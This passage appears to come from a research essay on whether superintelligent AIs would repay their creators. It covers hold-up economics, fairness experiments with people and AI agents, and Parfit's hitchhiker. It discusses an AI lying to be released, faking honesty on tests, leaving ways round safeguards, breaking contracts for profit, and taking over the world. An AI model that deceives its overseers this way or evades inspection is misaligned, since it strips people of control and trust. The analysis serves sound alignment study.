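A smaller share can still be worth more. If people went from owning everything to owning 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich. Millidge notes that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* also treats the comparison as encouraging. But those descendants could take jobs, which people in this scenario could not do. Even without stealing anything, AIs might also bid up the price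 of things people need. If people became ten times as rich while energy became twenty times as expensive, they could afford only half as much energy as before.

Humans might lose their political power along with their economic power. A comment on *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that groups that lost all their economic power but kept political power seem rare or nonexistent. A state that depended on AIs for its revenue could tax idle wealth heavily through a law that never mentions humans. Retired AIs would have to pay too, which would give them some reason to resist, but lawmakers could exempt the kinds of property that AIs tend to own.

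Guive does not claim that the convention would prevent every partial seizure. He considers Jefferson's plan economically rational but not just. It would have left tribes with perhaps a tenth of their land after a sale they were not entirely free to refuse. *On owning galaxies* raises the further danger that a superhuman AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a legally binding form. AIs' fear of being expropriated next protects better against sudden, open confiscation than against these slower losses, which give other AIs much less cause for alarm.

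### A creator's claim and an owner's claim

Even if the convention held, it would protect people because they own property, not because they helped pay for AI. In the running example, a buyer that respects property will not seize the adapted unit, but it can still offer the supplier 1 for it. The convention could make powerful AIs respect property, but the hold-up model already assumes that they do, so the hold-up would remain.

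AI developers could end up worse off than the supplier, because Guive's proposal would let people own "basically anything except AI". The AI, a developer's most expensive product, would own itself.

| Who | What they put into AI | What they own afterwards | What the convention protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model that the law later frees | The cost of training | No claim on the model | Nothing |
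| The same developer with a legal share of the model's wages | The cost of training | The share | The share, though the model may choose not to work |
| Owner of a data centre | The cost of the building and chips | The data centre | The data centre |
| Landowner who opposed AI | Nothing | The land | The land |
| Writer with no legal claim over the training data | Years of work | Nothing connected with AI | Nothing |

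The landowner ends up better off than the developer who trained the freed model, so the convention gives nobody a special reason to create AI. Developers who want to be repaid would have to turn their contribution into other property before their models are freed, for instance by charging customers early and buying land or data centres with the profits. Once the models were free, shares in the developer would be worth only what the company still owned or could earn.

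The convention also depends on AIs caring about securing their own property. *On owning galaxies* points out that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it became powerful. Such an AI might share wealth more equally, which would be good for most people but would not repay investors for their investments.

Most people own little, so a convention that protects property would do little for them once their wages were gone. Governments could spread ownership more widely while people still control the law, for example by buying land and data centres through a public fund in which every citizen holds a share.

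## What people and AI agents do when they can exploit a sunk investment

A lawsuit, lost trade or the fear of being robbed next can deter a stronger party from exploiting a weaker one. Even when it would lose nothing by exploiting the other side, the stronger party might hold back because it thinks a low offer is unfair or because it has given its word. Economists have measured how often people do this by having volunteers, nearly all of them students, play hold-up games for real money. In 2026, researchers had AI agents play one of these games.

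### Fairness among people

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson let business students in Stockholm invest 60 kronor, then about $7, to create 100. An anonymous buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the investor refused, neither got any of it. Each pair played only once, so standard theory predicts that nobody would invest.

In fact, 14 of the 40 investors went ahead, and the buyers offered them 49 on average. Four of the 14 buyers offered 80, the most common offer. This repays the 60 invested and splits the remaining 40 evenly, so these buyers took the sunk cost into account.

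Enough other buyers made low offers that the average investor lost about 13 kronor. If every buyer offered either 80 or nothing, investing would break even only if at least 75 per cent of them offered 80. Ellingsen and Johannesson cite an estimate from earlier experiments that about 40 per cent of people are this fair-minded. Fairness protects a very profitable investment much better than a marginal one, because fewer buyers need to be fair for the investor to break even. If an investment of 10 created 100, the fair share would be 55, and only 18 per cent of buyers would need to offer it.

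In *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, Yang (2021) reviews 26 such studies and finds the same pattern. People invest too little, but more than they would if everyone were selfish, and those who invest more usually receive more. But in one of the experiments, by Martin Dufwenberg and others, the stronger party could choose only between an equal split and leaving the investor almost nothing. More than half left the investor almost nothing, although the investor could then punish them at a cost to itself.

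Some generous offers may come from fear of a refusal. Three of the 14 Stockholm investors turned down their offers, two of which were 10 kronor. In the *trust game*, an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner alone decides how much to send back, so the partner has no refusal to fear. Yang reports that most partners still return something, though quite a few keep everything. Some people therefore limit what they take even when the investor cannot respond.

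Fair-minded people can disagree about what is fair. In the experiment in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004), both sides simultaneously named the share they wanted. Without communication, few people invested and pairs often failed to agree. An investor who spends 60 to produce 100 and wants 80, enough to recover the cost and half the gain, cannot reach a deal with a partner who considers an even split of the 100 fair. Yang adds that a selfish person can choose whichever standard of fairness pays best.

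An outsider can help investors if the stronger party has no influence over it. In experiments by Gerald Eisenkopf and Stephan Nüesch, which Yang describes, investors put in more and got more back when a randomly chosen third person with fixed pay divided the proceeds than when their partner did. In another version, the partner chose the third person, who earned more by being chosen often and could build a reputation with partners. Investors then put in less and got less back than they did with no third person. An arbitrator that depended on a powerful AI for its work could therefore leave people worse off than having none.

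### Promises and threats

Ellingsen and Johannesson repeated the 60-kronor game, except that one side could send the other a written message. The messages were not binding, and the two sides would never deal with each other again.

| Who could send a message | Investors who invested | Average offer | Average profit of those who invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| The investor | 64% | 63 | −6 |
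| The buyer | 53% | 70 | 9 |

Seventeen buyers explicitly promised 70 or 80 kronor. Ten of these promises led to an investment, and the buyers kept all ten. Investors mostly used their messages to ask for 80, and nine threatened to refuse anything below the share they suggested. Five buyers ignored such a threat, and only one of the five investors carried it out. Another accepted 30 after threatening to refuse anything below 80.

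These are small groups, and the increase in investment when buyers could write is not statistically significant. But the increase in investors' profits is significant, and the average investor made money only in the version of the game where buyers could write.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain why people kept promises but not threats. Suppose a buyer dislikes coming out ahead, and each krona of difference between the two sides' profits bothers it as much as losing β kronor. Giving the investor one more krona costs the buyer 1 but narrows the difference by 2, so the real sacrifice is only 1 − 2β. If breaking a promise feels as bad as losing l kronor, the buyer will raise its offer to keep one by as much as

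l/(1 − 2β),

up to the fair offer of 80. With l = 20, a buyer with no concern for fairness (β = 0) will give up only 20 kronor to keep its word. A moderately fair buyer (β = 0.25) will give up 40. From the offers, Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate l at about 24 kronor, though anything from 4 to 44 would fit.

A threat to refuse a low offer is harder to carry out. An investor who has spent 60 and accepts 50 loses 10 while the buyer gains 50, a difference of 60. Refusing costs the investor another 50 without making the outcome fairer, because the investor then loses 60 and the buyer gains nothing, still a difference of 60.

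On this account, the stronger side's promises are the credible ones because that side ends up with more and so values extra money less. This would help the creators of a powerful AI if the AI disliked inequality or breaking its word. If it disliked neither, both β and l would be zero, and the AI would pay no more than it would have without the promise.

### What a contract leads people to expect

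In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested contracts in an experiment with 960 participants. Their game is the running example in euros, with the same three contracts and a price of €15. Spending €8 raises a unit's value from €10 to €22.

The seller adapted the unit in 22 of 53 pairs (41.5 per cent) without a contract and in 15 of 64 (23.4 per cent) with a fixed price. The seller adapted it in 50 of 55 pairs (90.9 per cent) with an option that ruled out any other sale, and in 43 of 64 (67.2 per cent) with an option that let the buyer decline and make a new offer.

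Under the fixed price, the seller could exploit the buyer by delivering a plain unit. Of the 64 pairs, 46 signed, and about a third of the sellers in those pairs then spent 8 to adapt the unit, purely for the buyer's benefit. Buyers gained 7 from an adapted unit and lost 5 on a plain one, so those who signed lost about 1 each on average. As in Stockholm, many people behaved fairly, but too few for trusting a stranger to be profitable on average.

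The 67.2 per cent is the puzzling result because, in theory, an option that the buyer can set aside is worth no more than having no contract. Buyers' concern for fairness explains why sellers invest without a contract, but not why they invest more with a renegotiable one. The option doesn't make any new price possible, since a buyer without a contract could also offer 15.

Hoppe and Schmitz tentatively suggest that people judge an offer against what their contract led them to expect, an idea that Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. A seller whose contract mentions 15 may be angry at an offer of 1 and refuse it, even though refusing costs money. A buyer who expects this will offer more, which makes it safer for the seller to adapt the unit.

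The contract may also have settled which price was fair. A price of 15 leaves each side with 7 after the seller's cost. Without a contract, a buyer might think it fair to pay half of what the unit is worth, and a seller who expects that price does better by not adapting. The contract price supports an equal split after the seller's cost, which makes adapting profitable for the seller.

*Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (Hart, 2007) models how such feelings would affect a long relationship. A supplier does many useful things that no contract can specify, such as answering calls promptly or passing on information. Hart assumes that these take almost no effort and that people do them willingly for a partner who treats them well. If one partner demands a new price in breach of the contract's spirit, the relationship becomes "cold but correct". Both sides then do only what they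 can be made to do, and a fraction λ of the gains from trade is lost.

Suppose a product is worth 20 to the buyer and costs 10 to make, neither side has an alternative, and a hold-up destroys 40% of the gain from trade (λ = 0.4). A hold-up would then shrink the gain from 10 to 6 and leave each side with 3. The supplier gains by demanding a new price only if the contract price is below 13, and the buyer only if it is above 17, so neither has a reason to hold up the other at a price of 15. If the product's value then jumps to 40, a hold-up would leave each side with 9. The supplier would now gain by demanding a new price at any contract price below 19, including 15.

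The safe range is λ times the gains from trade, so resentment protects the contract by making hold-up less profitable. If neither side resented anything, λ would be zero and the range would shrink to a single price. Even with resentment, a large enough change in the product's value breaks the contract, as happened to General Motors and Fisher Body when demand for closed cars soared. The change would be much larger for a contract signed with an early AI system if the AI's abilities grew quickly.

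Hart and Moore also assume that people accept the original terms as fair because they agreed to them in a competitive market, where each side could have gone elsewhere. An AI owned by its developer has no such choice, so even one with human feelings about contracts might not consider itself bound by the terms.

The evidence for this theory is encouraging but incomplete. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder compared rigid contracts with flexible ones that left the price open until the parties knew more about costs and values. The results support the predicted trade-off. A flexible contract can adapt to events, but it gives people more to feel aggrieved about, and they respond by performing less well. However, the experiment was not about hold-up of an investment.

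In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) compared people renegotiating a contract with people who faced the same choices and payoffs without one, and found that an existing contract strongly affected how people bargained. Erlei and Reinhold found a substantially different pattern of poor performance from the one Fehr and colleagues reported. It also mattered whether the buyer had chosen the type of contract or the experimenters had imposed it. People seem to react to what a partner's choice of contract reveals about the partner, as well as to the terms.

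### AI agents in the same game

Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, play Hoppe and Schmitz's game. Each model acted as a sales or procurement agent for a company and was told to maximise that company's profit. In the prompts, the researchers explained the rules and payoffs and told the models that the two companies would never deal with each other again. They used 96 business scenarios, with amounts in thousands of dollars. In one, a supplier could adapt a water treatment unit to fit an aquarium's tanks.

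They added one arrangement that Hoppe and Schmitz had not tested, in which there was no contract but the prompt mentioned 15 as a common price for such units. If the number alone affected people's sense of fairness, it might affect the agents too.

| Arrangement | Should a selfish seller adapt? | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| No contract, but a price of 15 mentioned | No | Not tested | 0% |
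| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Option at 15, no other sale possible | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, buyer may make a new offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The seller adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a mentioned price or a renegotiable option. An Opus seller with a renegotiable option explained that the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer about 0, which the seller would accept. It concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." People and agents played in separate studies with different incentives, so the exact gaps between the last two columns mean little, but the difference in pattern is too large for that to explain.

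In these games, no seller invested unless the option protected it, so they could not show how a buyer would treat a seller that had already invested. To test this, Yao and colleagues told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit and asked what they would pay. No buyer used the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22.

In another test, buyers that had already agreed to deal continued their own conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol still offered 0 or 1. Claude Opus 5.5 offered at least the seller's cost of 8 in 11 of 64 cases without a contract, but in only 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option contract. This is the clearest sign of restraint in the study, but such offers were far too rare to make adapting worthwhile. On average, a seller would have received at most 1.43 more for an adapted unit than for a plain one.

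The sellers showed no resentment that might have deterred the buyers. In 768 trials, Yao and colleagues told a seller agent that it had spent the 8 and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half the seller's cost, and every seller accepted. In Hart's terms, λ was zero, so a buyer lost nothing by ignoring the contract price. However, Opus sellers sometimes refused an offer of exactly 0, which costs nothing to refuse. In one version of the game, they refused 21 of 65 such offers under the renegotiable option and only 2 of 96 without a contract. This looks a little like a human sense of entitlement, but in the version that asked for written reasons, Opus sellers accepted all 28 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option.

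### Checking for simpler explanations

An agent told to maximise profit might exploit its partner simply because of that instruction. Yao and colleagues removed the instruction and got the same result. Every seller adapted under the binding option, and none did without a contract or with a renegotiable one. Some of these prompts still described the payoffs as profit, so the researchers also tested a version without the payoff formulas or any mention of profit, and the pattern held. It also held when they dropped the sentence saying that the deal was a one-off, when the agents gave no written reasons, and when a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played against Sol.

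Across all these versions, only 2 of the 5,194 sellers who reached the decision adapted the unit without a binding option. Both expected the buyer to pay well. One, a DeepSeek seller, expected the full 22, but the buyer offered 1 and the seller lost 7.

The agents might also have been repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the binding option no longer made adapting worthwhile. This can happen in three ways:

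- The option price is below the value of a plain unit. The buyer will then buy the unit anyway, so adapting it only adds to the seller's costs.
- The option price is below the cost of adapting. In one case, a seller could spend 30 to secure a sale at 21.
- The option price is above the value of even an adapted unit, so the buyer will never buy.

Of the 185 sellers who faced such a choice, 184 did not adapt, but every seller adapted at prices that made adapting profitable. The agents were therefore working from the numbers they had been given rather than following a rule of thumb, although they may well have learned the method from economics textbooks.

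In the last set of games, the seller named the price. With no contract, every seller adapted the unit and asked for 21 or 22, nearly its full value to the buyer, and every buyer accepted. When the buyer held an option to buy at 15, no seller adapted the unit. The buyer would have used the option on an adapted unit, leaving the seller with 15 − 8 = 7, so the sellers asked about 10 for a plain unit instead. The contract reduced the two companies' joint gain from 14 to 10. A clause that protects one side can therefore prevent an investment that would have gone ahead without it.

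In these games, the agent that named the price took nearly everything and the other agent let it, regardless of which side each was on.

### Loyalty to an employer

Students in the human experiments who offered a fair price gave up their own money, whereas a procurement agent that offers 15 when the seller would accept 1 gives away 14 that belongs to its company. Many people would call that a breach of duty. The agents' behaviour may therefore reflect loyalty to the company as much as any lack of fairness. Removing the instruction about profit doesn't rule out loyalty, because every prompt still gave the agent a company to act for. A comparison with professional buyers spending their employers' money would be more informative than one with students.

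Whatever the motive, the result matters for companies that let AI agents trade for them. Two human managers might safely sign a renegotiable option because each would resent a partner who ignored it, but such a contract gives the investor no protection between these agents. The binding option worked every time, but the rules of the game enforced its ban on other sales, and real companies would find such a ban hard to maintain.

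The agents in the study also could not send each other messages, which was what helped investors most in Stockholm. The games therefore did not test whether an Opus buyer that had promised 15 would have paid it. Yao and colleagues cite one discouraging experiment, by Bhavyesh Sajja and others, in which AI agents wrote supply contracts in ordinary language and sometimes broke them for extra profit. They also cite work by Samuel Kirshner and others in which AI agents hiring a worker mostly chose enforceable incentives, whereas people often promised a bonus and relied on trust.

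### Why the games cannot settle how a superintelligence would behave

In these games, every agent works for someone else. A superintelligence deciding what to leave its creators would be acting on its own goals, whatever training had made them. An AI that bargains ruthlessly for its employer might be generous when acting for itself, as many human negotiators are. Or it might treat a supplier fairly and still see no reason to share anything with people.

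The games also involved no debt to a creator, since the seller had paid to adapt a water treatment unit, not to create the buyer. Both sides were AI models, so the study doesn't show how either model would treat a human investor, let alone one who had trained it. And the agents gained nothing for themselves by exploiting their partners, whereas a superintelligence might be deciding who controls most of the world's resources.

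A superintelligence that ignored property law would also have a different kind of power. It would resemble the partner in a trust game, who alone decides what to give back, more than the buyer in these games. Yao and colleagues did not run a trust game. People who play it often return something, but they are dealing with others like themselves over small sums, in a laboratory where the experimenter makes sure nobody can lose more. Their behavior is weak evidence even of how people with real power over strangers would act.

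The study does count against the hopeful assumption that a model trained on human writing will pick up people's reluctance to exploit a partner who has already invested. The training data must have included a great deal about fairness, but in a business role the models almost never acted on it. Opus occasionally made generous offers, which suggests that it has some of this reluctance and that context can bring it out. Developers could try to strengthen the reluctance through training and use games like these to test whether that worked.

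Such a test would be more informative if the model failed it. A model has little to gain by pretending to be greedier than it is, so repeated exploitation probably shows how it behaves in that role. A fair offer, however, could be a pretence, since the model loses nothing by being generous in a laboratory.

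## Honouring a past investment as a matter of policy

The AI agents that offered 1 for an adapted unit worth 22 reasoned from their position at the time of purchase, when the seller had already spent its 8. A *policy-level reasoner* asks which general rule would have served it best, and follows that rule even when breaking it once would benefit it. Such an agent might repay an investor even without a court to enforce repayment, the prospect of future trade or a sense of fairness, but whether it would repay its creators depends on why they built it.

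### A lift out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. Because he is a hopeless liar, the driver can see this and leaves him there for the night. Parfit cannot escape by deciding to pay, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

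Decision theorists now use a harsher version called Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a hitchhiker who is dying and values rescue at $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best outcome. At the cash machine, paying would only make the hitchhiker $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that a person would most like to learn they had done. A hitchhiker already in the city would learn from paying only that he was $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money too. Neither hitchhiker can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both to die.

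Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. The driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do by modelling his reasoning, and the two should reach the same answer, as two working calculators do when given the same sum. He therefore pays, because if his reasoning led him to keep the money, the reasoning in her model would too, and he would never reach the city.

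The driver does not need to be nearly so perceptive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes one who detects lies 70 per cent of the time. If she judges payers and non-payers equally well, a hitchhiker who would pay has a 70 per cent chance of rescue, worth 0.7 × $999,000 = $699,300 on average, while one who would not pay has a 30 per cent chance, worth $300,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy even if she is right only slightly more than half the time. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* likewise notes that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, provided the improved chance of survival is worth more than $1,000.

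### Whether it is rational to pay

Parfit, who devised the story, agreed that people who cannot deceive others should make themselves trustworthy, but he denied that this makes it rational to pay once they are home.

Parfit gave another case, in which two people share a desert island. One forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island, and he always carries out his threats. The victim does well to become someone who ignores threats, since the other man would then gain nothing by making them. One day the other man forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to become such a person, but still irrational for him to refuse the coconut.

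Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of causal decision theory would themselves choose to be bound in advance to pay the driver. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had done so. Their theory requires an agent to imagine its own decision procedure giving a different output, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. They admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

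Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a puzzle with the same structure that most people answer differently. An agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another. A predictor filled the second box only because it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think the agent should take both boxes, although this is equivalent to cheating the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may feel differently about the driver because cheating her would betray someone who had saved a life. An AI without that feeling would have only the argument as a reason to pay her.

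Both sides agree that an agent whose behaviour others can predict does better if it is disposed to pay. They disagree about whether it has reason to pay once it has been rescued, which matters especially for an AI that can rewrite its own dispositions. On Parfit's view, such an AI would have reason to delete its disposition to pay once it no longer needed anyone's trust. A functional decision theorist would treat the deletion as another way of not paying, which the driver would have foreseen.

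### The supplier as the driver

Hold-up has the same order of moves, with the supplier as the driver and the buyer as the hitchhiker. The standard model also assumes that the supplier perfectly predicts what the buyer will do, so the supplier never adapts the unit for a selfish buyer. The supplier would adapt it if it foresaw that the buyer would pay enough.

In the running example, that payment must be at least 8 to cover the supplier's cost. If the buyer can otherwise get a plain unit worth 10 for free, it gains from an adapted unit worth 22 only at a price below 12. If it would otherwise get no unit, it gains at any price below 22. A buyer that can get plain units for free would therefore not adopt a policy of paying 15, the price in the earlier option contract, unless the supplier gave it something in return.

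The argument does not determine a price within this range. A buyer choosing its own policy would pay slightly more than 8, which would repay the supplier's investment but give it almost none of the gain. The supplier could announce that it never adapts a unit for less than 11, but the buyer might not believe it. Parfit distinguishes a *warning*, which would hurt only the other side if carried out, from a *threat*, which would hurt both. If the supplier says it will refuse to adapt the unit for 7, that is a warning, because refusing would save it a loss of 1. If it says it will refuse 9, that is a threat, because refusing would lose the supplier a profit of 1 and the buyer a gain of 3. A buyer with a policy of ignoring threats would still respond to the warning.

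Mistaken predictions matter more here than in the desert. If one in ten of the buyers that the supplier trusts fails to pay, it needs about 8.9 from each of the others to break even. Say the price is 9. Let x be the chance that the supplier adapts the unit if the buyer would later pay, and y the chance that it does so if the buyer would not. An adapted unit is worth 12 more to the buyer than a plain one, so paying a price p is the better policy if

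x × (12 − p) > 12 × y.

At a price of 9, x must be more than four times y. If the supplier judges buyers correctly 70 per cent of the time, a payer gains 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and a cheat gains 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. At 90 per cent accuracy, the payer gains 2.7 and the cheat 1.2. The hitchhiker could rely on a less accurate driver because his rescue was worth a thousand times its price, while the adaptation is worth only a third more than its price.

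### Investors who would have invested anyway

If the supplier adapts every unit, whatever it expects the buyer to do, then x and y are both 1. The condition becomes 12 − p > 12, which is false at any price above zero. A buyer that never pays gets a unit worth 22 for free, so a policy-level reasoner would pay nothing, for the same reason that it would have paid a supplier who was watching for cheats.

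Yudkowsky and Soares explain this limit with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking keeps smoking, because stopping would not remove the lesion, and the lesion does not respond to predictions of what she will do. An investor who ignores how an AI will later behave is like the lesion in this respect.

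Many of AI's builders appear to be investors of this kind, since they expect customers to repay them first or fear that a rival will build the same thing. A developer with either motive would build its AI even if it knew that no future AI would repay it, so the AI would not have had to promise anything to be built.

Careless investors can also undermine a careful investor's claim to repayment. Suppose one backer withdraws because it predicts that the AI will never repay it, and another immediately takes its place. The same AI is created either way, so it gains nothing by being the kind of AI that repays the first backer.

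Creators may still deserve something in return. An AI might reciprocate out of gratitude or a sense of fairness, but those motives are separate from the reasoning that leads the hitchhiker to pay.

### Whether people can read an AI

Although Yudkowsky and Soares devised a theory that favours paying the driver, they do not expect a superintelligence to keep a promise to people. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a young AI that does not care about people at all but can still be shut down by them. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it will later devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future they would want, and the AI accepts.

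An AI that promises to be friendly may be sincere, lying or mistaken about what it will do once it has grown. People cannot tell which, so they would release it in every case. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, another page of the supplement, states that humanity "treats betrayers and dealkeepers alike". In the condition above, x therefore equals y, and the AI gains nothing by keeping its word.

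The supplement compares people to someone buying a used car who knows nothing about engines. A working car is worth $10,000 to the customer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. If the salesman picked a car at random, the customer would gain on average by buying if more than 80 per cent of the cars worked. But a salesman who can spot an ignorant customer will bring out a broken car, even if he sells working ones to mechanics. An AI might likewise keep its promises only to people who can check whether it has kept them.

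The AI could offer tools for reading its mind or safeguards against its own betrayal. According to the supplement, people could not tell whether the tools worked, and an AI clever enough to build strong safeguards could also leave a way round them. Even a sincere young AI might be unable to bind the superintelligence it became, just as few adults feel bound by a promise they made at four.

Parties do better when each can see how the other makes decisions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma after examining each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code differs. No one can yet prove such a thing about a large neural network.

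Parfit saw the same loophole among people. He wrote that it may be best of all to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break any promise in secret. He closed the loophole by assuming that nobody could deceive anyone, perhaps because of cheap and accurate lie detectors. With AI, the main dispute is whether such a detector can exist.

### How small a payment could survive

Even poor detection might be enough to secure a small payment. Suppose an AI would gain nothing without its release, and that its promise is to give people a share s of everything it gains. The condition then becomes

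s < 1 − y/x.

If people are 10 per cent less likely to release this AI when it would betray them, it does better by giving them any share of its resources below 10 per cent than by betraying them. If they are only a millionth less likely, it could give them just under a millionth and still do better. A millionth of the resources a superintelligence might reach in space could be worth far more than the whole Earth.

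This is a good reply to anyone who says that people must read an AI perfectly. People may well be more likely to release a kind AI than a cruel one, but x and y describe the same AI, so the relevant question is whether they would have held it back if it were going to behave differently later. The supplement predicts that a superintelligence would conclude in hindsight that they would have released "any old AI". It could check the records of its own inspection to see whether anyone had examined the part of its reasoning that determined its later conduct.

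If the inspectors relied on what the AI said or how it behaved in tests, a betrayer could have produced the same evidence, so even a tiny payment would have gained the AI nothing. The argument is weaker if the inspectors had tools that had caught some betrayers of a similar design, because the AI could not then be sure that it would have got past them.

Pressure from rivals makes this harder. In the supplement's example, a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the young AI. The young AI has a strong reason to want an honest deal. But suppose its developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would keep a promise to hand over half of the universe. The promise is worth 5 per cent of the universe on average, which is better than certain death, so the developer releases the AI. The developer would have released an AI that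 looked identical but planned to break the promise, for the same reason. The AI therefore has no incentive to keep the promise, and the developer's only basis for the 10 per cent estimate is the hope that the AI is honest by nature.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) suggests a way for people to respond to an AI's conduct without first having to determine its intentions. If humanity ever builds a superintelligence that shares human aims, humanity could use it to run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. An AI that took over a simulated world and spared its people would receive ten real planets. An AI that took over the real world could not rule out being in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated, so it should spare them if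 it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven.

Soares doubts that people have much chance of succeeding and thinks that any who did might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few committed people could provide enough planets, and he promises to be one of them. The proposal also requires the AI to commit itself before it becomes clever enough to tell a simulation from reality. Even if all this worked, the planets would reward an AI for sparing people whether or not they had helped to build it, so someone who had campaigned against AI would benefit as much as the developer.

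### An AI that keeps its word

A more hopeful proposal relies on honesty instead of calculation. Developers would look for an AI of roughly human ability that never lies and can commit itself to a course of action. They would tell it truthfully that people are in danger of losing the world to another AI. They would offer to let it grow far beyond human ability if it promised to prevent this for a thousand years, interfere with people as little as possible, and leave them half of the universe. If it refused, they would eventually pause it.

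An AI that never lies can say it will keep a promise only if that is true. If it prefers the deal to being paused, it commits itself to keeping the promise so that it can truthfully say yes. Parfit's traveller could not do this because he knew he would never act against his own interests. The honest AI also has a further reason to keep the promise, because it gave its word. It would do so even for developers who had merely guessed it was honest, whereas a policy-level reasoner might give them nothing. The buyers in Stockholm who kept their promises to strangers behaved a little like this, though for far smaller sums.

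The main attraction is that the AI could have values quite alien to human ones and still leave people their half. Some people would probably keep such a promise to aliens, which suggests that this kind of honesty is at least possible. An AI with it may also be much easier to find or create than one that wants everything people want.

The supplement is more pessimistic. It attributes human honour to an evolutionary shortcut, since a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to work out when cheating would damage one's reputation. Training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut in an AI. Human honour also often fails when power is unequal, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. The supplement accepts that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals, but it predicts that they will stop doing so as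 they become superintelligent. Nobody has been able to test this prediction. The argument from evolution also applies less directly to models trained on human writing, which can copy honourable conduct without evolving it.

Finding the honest AI would still be very hard, because the dishonest ones would also say yes. If one candidate in 1,000 is honest, and a test passes every honest candidate and 1 per cent of the dishonest ones, about ten dishonest AIs will pass for each honest one. For an AI that passes to be more likely honest than not, the test would have to pass fewer than one in 1,000 of the dishonest candidates. A dishonest candidate that knew about the test would have reason to fake honesty, and training AIs to do well on it might only make them better at faking. Developers might therefore have to study AIs that knew nothing of the outside world, in enough depth to understand how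 they thought about promises.

An honest AI might also fail to keep its promise. It would have to preserve its commitment while rewriting its own mind, perhaps over what it experienced as millions of years. It would have to work out what counts as interfering with people, which no short promise could define. It might decide that a promise made under the threat of being paused did not bind it, or that promises to a different species did not count. People who are honest in daily life have seldom considered such cases, so their everyday honesty is a poor guide to how they would act in them.

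Developers who could confidently recognise an honest AI might not need a bargain, because the same skill might let them build an AI that wanted to help people anyway. This objection is weaker if honesty is easier to find than a desire to help. The lack of time is harder to answer, because studying candidates carefully could take decades and competitors would not wait. Anyone who tried would first need some way to hold them back.

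### What would give the builders a claim

A developer pays to train an AI before anyone can examine it. That spending could support a claim only if the developer had predicted how the AI would treat its creators and would have stopped if the prediction had been bad. The developer would also have needed to understand what its training methods produce well enough for the prediction to depend on how the AI actually reasons. The decision to release the AI or give it more computing power comes later, so it can depend on an inspection. A promise made at that stage would reward people for letting the AI go free, and would cover the cost of building it only if they had also asked for that in return.

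To bargain with a policy-level reasoner, the builders would need to be able to detect a future betrayer at least some of the time, and be willing to keep it confined even when a rival was about to release something worse. They would also have to state what they wanted in terms the AI could not later reinterpret. The AI would have to see that its freedom had depended on its later conduct, and keep reasoning this way after it had become more capable than everyone who could check. Bargaining with an honest AI would depend less on the builders' judgement at the moment of release, but they would have to get an explicit promise from it and be right about its honesty.

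Today's developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to models that do not yet exist, for reasons that would hold even if no AI ever repaid them, so a policy-level reasoner would owe them nothing for that money. Later models could still come to owe them something if developers refused to train or release any model whose future conduct they could not predict, and kept refusing even when it was expensive.
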